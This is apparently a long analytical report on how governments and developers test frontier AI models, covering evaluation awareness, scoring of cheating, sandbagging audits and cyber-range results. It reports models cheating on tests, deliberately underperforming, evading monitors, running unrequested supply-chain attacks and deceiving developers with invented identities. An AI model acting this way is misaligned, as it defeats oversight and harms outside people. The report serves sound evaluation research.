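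Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, reports that the newer model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The percentages don't form a single trend, because they come from different models and tests. Counts based on written reasoning also miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down, which were about eight times as common as written ones in Mythos Preview.

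OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the company's methods and the limits of each. In it, OpenAI wrote that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models detect inconsistent answers from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem so to the next. Even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations can look artificial if a simulated tool contradicts itself.

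Whether a model recognises a test matters less for a hacking test than for a test of good behaviour. A practice network doesn't have to look real to measure a model's skill, as long as the model does its best.

### What the model takes the test to be for

A model's guess about the purpose of a test can matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measures whether an agent heeds warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae.

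When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for an attack. These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose or a wrong one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

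The test cases matched real ones only approximately. Success in the study also meant heeding a warning rather than solving a hard problem, so the study doesn't show how much a capability score would change. A similar effect on capability scores is plausible, though. A model might answer a chemistry test vaguely if it takes it for a check on its discretion, but as fully as it can if it takes it for an exam. Reviewers can check for this with little effort by running some of the tasks with several different stated purposes. If a model scores 50% with one stated purpose and 35% with another, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the 50% is better evidence of what it can do.

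### One model, three time horizons

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

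METR normally counts such runs as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the 50% time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) in two other ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

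The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although both come from the same runs of the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the higher figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. An official who saw only the lower figure would think Sol an unremarkable model for its time, while one who saw only the higher figure might think it could replace a programmer for weeks.

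The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at day-long tasks. It succeeds honestly in six, fails honestly in eight and cheats in six. Its success rate is 6/20, or 30%, if testers count cheating as failure, 6/14, or 43%, if they exclude the runs with cheating, and 12/20, or 60%, if they count cheating as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore longer than a day if cheating counts as success, and shorter than a day under the other two rules.

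If the testers had made cheating impossible, each of the six runs would have ended in an honest success or an honest failure. Ignoring chance variation, the model's honest success rate is therefore between 30% and 60%. Leaving those runs out gives the right rate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out makes its score too high.

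Leaving runs out also removes data on the tasks where testers already have the least. For Sol, METR had no data left for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is also weak because it describes tasks many times longer than any in the suite, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer.

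METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models. It also concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. These conclusions may well be right, but METR made little use of the time horizon in reaching them.

The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. In the invented example, that would take at least six new runs, and many more if the loophole was also present in runs where the model didn't use it. In a hacking test, the reviewers should also keep the cheating run as evidence. Breaking into the scoring program doesn't show that a model can take over the practice network, but it is still a successful break-in, and the reviewers may learn more from it than from the score.

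### Why testers have to read transcripts

METR could calculate three figures only because it had identified which runs involved cheating. A scoring program that checks only for the right answer would have recorded every successful cheat as a success, and the report would have given a horizon of more than 270 hours with no warning about the cheating.

Automatic graders help detect cheating, but people still need to check their verdicts against what the model did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When the writer skimmed the model's own account of its work, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference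 mattered. Automatic graders can also make mistakes, as Riegler and colleagues found when theirs counted refusals as successful attacks. Testers therefore need to compare the model's report with its code, its commands and the state of the target machine.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change how often it cheats. Peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt the model, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative". If the result holds, testers could add a similar line to get a capability score less distorted by cheating, but they couldn't use the 7% rate to predict how often the model cheats when working for a customer.

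Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports tests by the company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, about seven times its rate in Gray Swan's tests. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects the rate.

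Differences this large make it harder to compare models. If reviewers count cheating as failure, a model that cheats in half of its runs can't score above 50%, even if it could solve every task honestly. A model that rarely cheats and solves 55% of the tasks would look more capable. When a developer trains its next model to cheat less, the score may rise without any gain in skill.

### UK AISI's auditing games

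Cheating often leaves evidence in the code or the logs, but a sandbagging model only has to give a wrong answer, which looks the same as an ordinary mistake. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI studied whether testers can tell the difference. One team hid sandbagging models among honest ones, and another tried to pick them out (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

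The red team and the blue team each had three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, so they did badly on some tests unless given the password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them misleading features. The blue team got the models' scores and weights, and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. The tests included science questions, coding, and capture-the-flag challenges.

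In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, about one working week for four people. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception, but it could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 good answers from a stronger model. It classified a model correctly if it put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or 50% or less for an honest model.

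| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate without training | Blue team's estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

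Without training, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worse of the two sandbaggers. With training, it judged two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple, but got Oak wrong. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The team's estimates may be more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confidence.

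The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine and the blue team couldn't tell from transcripts that it was sandbagging. The probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning helped most. Training on one correct worked example from the same kind of test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, though some of this work was done after the game. Examples from other kinds of test did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The blue team missed Oak in the second phase because it ran out of time to train it on a capture-the-flag task, the only kind on which Oak held back. A short review could easily miss a sandbagging model for the same reason.

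Fine-tuning sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This matters much less for measuring capability than for accusing the model or its developer. If showing a model one worked example raises its score from 40% to 70%, reviewers can report 70% without knowing whether it had been holding back or had misunderstood the format.

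These results come from one blue team and ten models, some of them from an easier practice game, so they don't give a reliable error rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game started from the same Llama model, and every test had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons to hold back. But a model that plans its underperformance in written reasoning may be easier to catch than Cedar, which didn't need to plan.

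### Whether released models hold back unprompted

There is good evidence that released models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but little that they do so unprompted in ordinary capability tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag in evaluations without detection when the company's staff pushed it to evade their monitors. This finding does not show that the model tends to sandbag without such pressure.

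Other evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to draw out bad behaviour. In its 2025 work with Apollo Research, OpenAI found models from three companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their tasks, a category much broader than sandbagging. Apollo has also reported sandbagging by Meta's Muse Spark, apparently to preserve its deployment, in tests where the model called the scenarios honeypots. That is closer to unprompted sandbagging, but reviewers can infer little from a test that gives a model a reason to fail about how often it fails on purpose in a routine set of hacking tasks.

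The most direct claim about a real pre-release review is thezvi's guess that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised its biology tests and was less inclined to do well on them. The guess is based on some of its scores being slightly below those of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio described the model as highly capable, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models". But another outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, which would also need explaining if the guess were right. Small declines on some tests and gains on others could also come from chance or from what OpenAI emphasised in training. Fine-tuning GPT-6.2 Astra on a few correct answers and testing it again would help to show whether it could have scored higher.

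The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since the blue team missed Cedar even with a week and access to the model's weights. Redwood Research argues that if models often recognise audits and can hide their aims when they do, auditors shouldn't expect to catch them. METR found some comfort in Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a clean transcript from Astra is weaker evidence of an honest effort than one from Sol.

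For now, refusals, short token limits and poor scaffolds are better-documented causes of low scores than deliberate failure by the model, so reviewers should check for them first when a score is unexpectedly low.

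## What government reviews have found, and how the findings held up

Government reviewers have published few results on named models, and most of those concern hacking. For biology and chemistry, UK AISI has mostly published general trends, which outsiders can't easily compare with later events. The hacking results are detailed enough to compare across models, and some have already turned out to be too low.

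### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. AISI lists two joint "pre-deployment" evaluations from that year. The first, published on 19 November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, published on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1.

The reviews' results are now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. But the reviews showed that two governments could test the same unreleased model together. The White House request of September 2026 would have prevented such joint testing, because it put the American test first.

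### Safeguard findings in 2025

The main findings published in 2025 concerned safeguards and product security, so they say little about what the models could do.

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product in which a model operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

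CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, its team combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The full attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the flaws as harmless.

Both institutes also attacked the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised UK AISI's results on safeguards in general. The time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in a later one,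 roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

Two months later, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Breaking in took several hours with the methods of 2025, but an attacker with the newer technique might need less time or skill.

### Claude Mythos Preview and "The Last Ones"

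Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected partners. UK AISI tested the model before general release and published the results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and an average of five attempts per task.

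Challenges like these test one skill at a time. Real intruders have to explore a network, break into one machine, use what they find there to reach the next, and keep going for hours or days. UK AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test these skills together. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

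The three complete runs account for much of that difference. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs contributed 96 of them. The other seven runs completed the remaining 124, or about 18 each, which is only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged. So Mythos Preview often got stuck at about the same point as its predecessor but sometimes completed every step, and for an attacker who can try again, those occasional successes matter far more than the average.

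Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. A scoring program would have recorded a failed industrial-control test, but the reviewers knew where the attempts had stopped and could see that the failure was very little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

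UK AISI concluded from the success that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no defenders and few of the security tools that real networks have, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the model would probably have done better with more.

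The post gives the number of runs and the token limit for every model it compares, which is enough to judge how much chance might have affected the results. But it omits how long UK AISI had access to Mythos Preview and how much of that time the testers spent improving the scaffold, so readers can't tell how close they came to the model's best possible performance.

### The newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5

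In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these results, calculated with the exact method used earlier for one success in ten. It also includes the later results from Zero Energy.

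| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
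| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the older one in three of ten, but ten runs each are too few to show that the newer one was better. The confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap from 26% to 65%. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded in total, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

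For the same reason, these figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than either version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and UK AISI's results are compatible with that. But equal scores don't show that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do, since both models might be dangerous.

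The Cooling Tower results are a little more informative. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, there were three successes in 20, all with the newer version. If the two versions were equally good, all three successes would fall to the newer one by chance about one time in ten. That is weak evidence of a real improvement. The first checkpoint may instead have been able to finish the range occasionally and been unlucky. Either way, anyone who concluded from April's failure that the model could not finish the range would have had to revise that conclusion within weeks.

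UK AISI judged that the newer checkpoint performed better, and warned that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new model release.

### Attacks that nobody had asked for

UK AISI also found dangerous behaviour when one of its own tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. It ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to the institute's account, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, which could have harmed anyone who later used the software.

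UK AISI had turned on internet access so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. UK AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The incident is therefore good evidence that these models will sometimes attack outsiders when their instructions don't clearly forbid it, but weaker evidence that they will do so against clear instructions.

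UK AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. It published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task's scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, so its zero is less certain.

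The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If each model had 48 runs, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so this comparison is much more reliable than the one between the two Mythos checkpoints.

Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. UK AISI then narrowed the instructions to permit only listed local systems, but Astra still completed some attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

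These results concern the model's tendencies, but they also imply some capability, since Astra completed an attack. UK AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It might have been more or less reckless on a real network. The institute thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave the opposite ranking. In OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket notes that the announcement left out outside testers' contrary findings, although OpenAI's system card described them. Both results could be accurate, because they come from different scenarios. On 9 September OpenAI added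 a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and accessed files that weren't public. This later incident shows that agents from the same developer do leave their assigned tasks in the real world, but it can't confirm the 29.2% rate found for Astra.

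### Zero Energy

By autumn The Last Ones had become too easy for the models. UK AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in.

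The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate Windows domains. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, runs automated protection on its machines and reserves a workstation for administrators. The model starts with no login details, on a machine that has access to the network. It has to recover the research domain administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse to log in. The testers gave the models this objective but no hints.

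Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with so few runs, this difference is too large for chance to explain. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, which almost any attacker could afford.

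UK AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the institute says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Governments rarely back a developer's claim that its own product is dangerous in public statements.

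UK AISI says the misconfigured router meant that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore concerns what they can do once they have a foothold in a network, and doesn't show that they could get in from outside. The next version will test each starting position separately.

Help Net Security lists several other limits that UK AISI disclosed:

- No human or AI team watched the network or responded to the attack.
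- The testers had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that most organisations have.
- The test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

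The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The results do show the minimum the models can do under test conditions, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. They don't set a minimum for attacks on real companies, because nobody was trying to stop the models in the test and a real security team might catch them.

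The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, made this distinction, saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The simulation's lack of a security team is therefore little reassurance to organisations with weaker networks that nobody monitors.

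### Forecasts that were too low

UK AISI tracks how fast AI hacking ability improves by estimating the best models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and the government published that figure the following month. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

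UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If that task length doubled every eight months, a model a year later would manage tasks of about 45 minutes, compared with about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Some of the change may come from a real speed-up and some from having more models to measure. To check whether any one model was responsible for the February estimate, UK AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well below eight. Using METR's results, it also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which suggests that the revised figure isn't specific to UK AISI's own test.

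The estimates for the newest models are less reliable. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test shows that its ability exceeds a certain level but not by how much. UK AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

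UK AISI's later forecasts were also too low. It wrongly predicted that Zero Energy would last through 2026, and Engadget quotes de Zoete as saying that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". According to CursDeGuvernare, UK AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and progress still exceeded them.

The reviewers' measurements have therefore held up better than their predictions. Nobody has shown that Mythos Preview couldn't do what UK AISI said it did in April. The predictions underestimated progress because they assumed the next models would improve at the old rate. An official reading UK AISI's next forecast would be wise to prepare for faster progress than it predicts, though a few underestimates don't guarantee another.

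It would also be harder to notice if a range made models look more dangerous than they are, rather than less, because the evidence would be attacks that failed or never happened, and criminals don't publish those. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which show that the danger isn't confined to simulations. But people direct or assist with at least some of the work in an "AI-assisted" attack, so these cases can't confirm how well a model performs alone.

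What testers find in a closed model fairly soon applies to models with published weights too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that recent models with published weights performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint assessment with CAISI, published the same month, found that one such model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models. A closed model first finished The Last Ones in April 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap applies there too, models that anyone can download would reach that level between August and November. After a warning based on a closed model, defenders would therefore have a few months before attackers could download a similarly capable model and avoid the closed model's filters.

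### What reviews missed, and what they changed

There is no clear public case of ordinary users finding a dangerous capability that a government review had looked for and missed. The nearest case is Cooling Tower, where the reviewers themselves corrected the result using a newer version of the model. In the British work on token budgets in March 2026, the testers also found successes that a lower limit would have hidden, and they found them before anyone outside did.

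This record is less reassuring than it seems. To identify an ability that a review missed, an outsider needs to know what the reviewers tested and which abilities they thought the model lacked, but reviewers rarely publish the latter. A criminal who discovers such an ability has good reason to keep it secret. And when reviewers never receive a model, as happened with Mythos 5.1, the gap doesn't appear in the record as an error.

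Cheating makes even the published results harder to check. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The accuracy of a published success rate therefore depends on how well the reviewers identified the runs that broke the rules.

There is also no clear public case of a government review stopping or delaying a release. OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done. UK AISI had found similar problems in GPT-6 Astra, and its results may have influenced how OpenAI tested the successor, but Jain didn't mention those results when explaining the decision. GPT-6 Astra went on sale after UK AISI's tests, with safeguards that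 OpenAI had designed to block the problem behaviour.

Reviews have had smaller effects. OpenAI says that work by CAISI and UK AISI improved the security of its products. Based on the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, repair flaws within hours instead of days, and take offline any systems they can't monitor or update. This advice might prevent more harm than delaying one model by a few weeks, especially since other developers' models are not far behind.

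### What outsiders can't check in the United States

Nearly everything outsiders know about recent government tests comes from Britain. The American framework is confidential, as CBS News reported in September, so outsiders don't know which tests it requires, what score makes a model "covered" or how the agencies treat a negative result.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. Its joint report on Kimi K3 appeared in July, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press investigation, reported on 8 November that CAISI had still not resumed. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, so most of what it knows about unreleased models may never have been public.

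The same investigation cites two former government officials, speaking anonymously, who said that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

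Both could turn out to be right, because the White House has the power to get CAISI better access and funding and also to suppress an inconvenient result. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but there would be none even if someone had, because CAISI no longer publishes.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. If they publish test questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test becomes useless. A detailed account of a successful attack would also teach others how to carry it out. Zero Energy makes this concern more pressing, because the models devised techniques that the designers hadn't planned for.

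Even the choice of questions can reveal a secret. If an intelligence agency tests whether a model can exploit a certain flaw in a widely used router, anyone who sees the test learns that the agency knows about the flaw. A precise score could also help criminals decide which model to pay for. American reviews are voluntary, so a company that expects public embarrassment may decline the next one.

These reasons justify withholding questions, attack methods and intelligence about particular enemies. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the dates of a test, the number of runs, the token limit, or whether the safeguards were on. A criminal gains almost nothing from knowing that reviewers ran a model ten times with 100 million tokens, but anyone interpreting the result needs that information to tell a serious test from a quick look.

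Secrecy also hides mistakes. UK AISI disclosed that its router was misconfigured, so readers know that the models started with more access than intended. If a classified test had the same fault, the officials who relied on it might never hear of it, and no outside expert could point it out. Besides the general public, secrecy harms hospitals and water companies, which need to know how quickly attacks are improving but have few staff with security clearances.

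The Associated Press compares government testing of AI models to car safety testing, in which the American government crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public. The case for openness is simpler for cars, because publishing a crash test doesn't help anybody cause a crash. But the comparison shows what buyers and manufacturers lose when a government keeps its test results to itself.

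Delaying publication can resolve part of the conflict. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and OpenAI described the flaws CAISI found that September, which left time to fix them first. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy gives success counts, costs, running times and a long list of faults in the test, but describes the models' methods only in general terms, such as protocol analysis and cryptography. CAISI could publish the same kind of summary some weeks after each release and keep the tests classified. It could also disclose any request from a developer or a White House office to change the summary, as METR does when a company has to approve its reports.

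## Checking the developer's own evidence

Reviewers with thirty days and a small budget can check the developer's tests without repeating every one. They can ask how the staff chose and ran the tests, read the transcripts, rerun a sample and decide whether the company's conclusion follows. Financial auditors similarly check a selection of a company's transactions rather than rebuild its accounts.

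The developer's own tests may also get more out of the model than a visiting team could in a month, but outsiders can't judge much of this work without seeing unpublished details. Epoch AI looked at developers' biological tests in June 2025 and found that only the automatically graded question sets came with enough information to interpret the results clearly. Those question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

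### One claim, checked step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give a beginner meaningful help with making a known biological weapon, and offers three results as evidence. The model scored 46% on 200 virology questions, below the company's danger threshold of 60%. It failed all 400 runs of a laboratory planning task. In a study of 40 volunteers, those who had the model did not do significantly better than those who had only the internet.

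The reviewers first establish exactly what the developer is claiming. For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has a separate section on "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, because evidence that a beginner can't make a known weapon doesn't show that an expert couldn't design a new one. The reviewers also ask which version of the model produced each result and whether it refused any of the questions.

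Next, the government testers ask for a list of every biological test the company ran on the model, including those it abandoned. If the list has ten tests and the company reported three, the seven unreported tests may be early drafts of those three, or may include the two on which the model did best.

Then the reviewers read transcripts. Suppose a broken tool caused 20 of the 400 failures. If they read 60 transcripts chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. But if the only problem is one sound plan that the grader wrongly marked as a failure, they have a 15% chance of seeing it. So they should also pick some transcripts deliberately, such as the longest runs and those that the grader scored as near misses.

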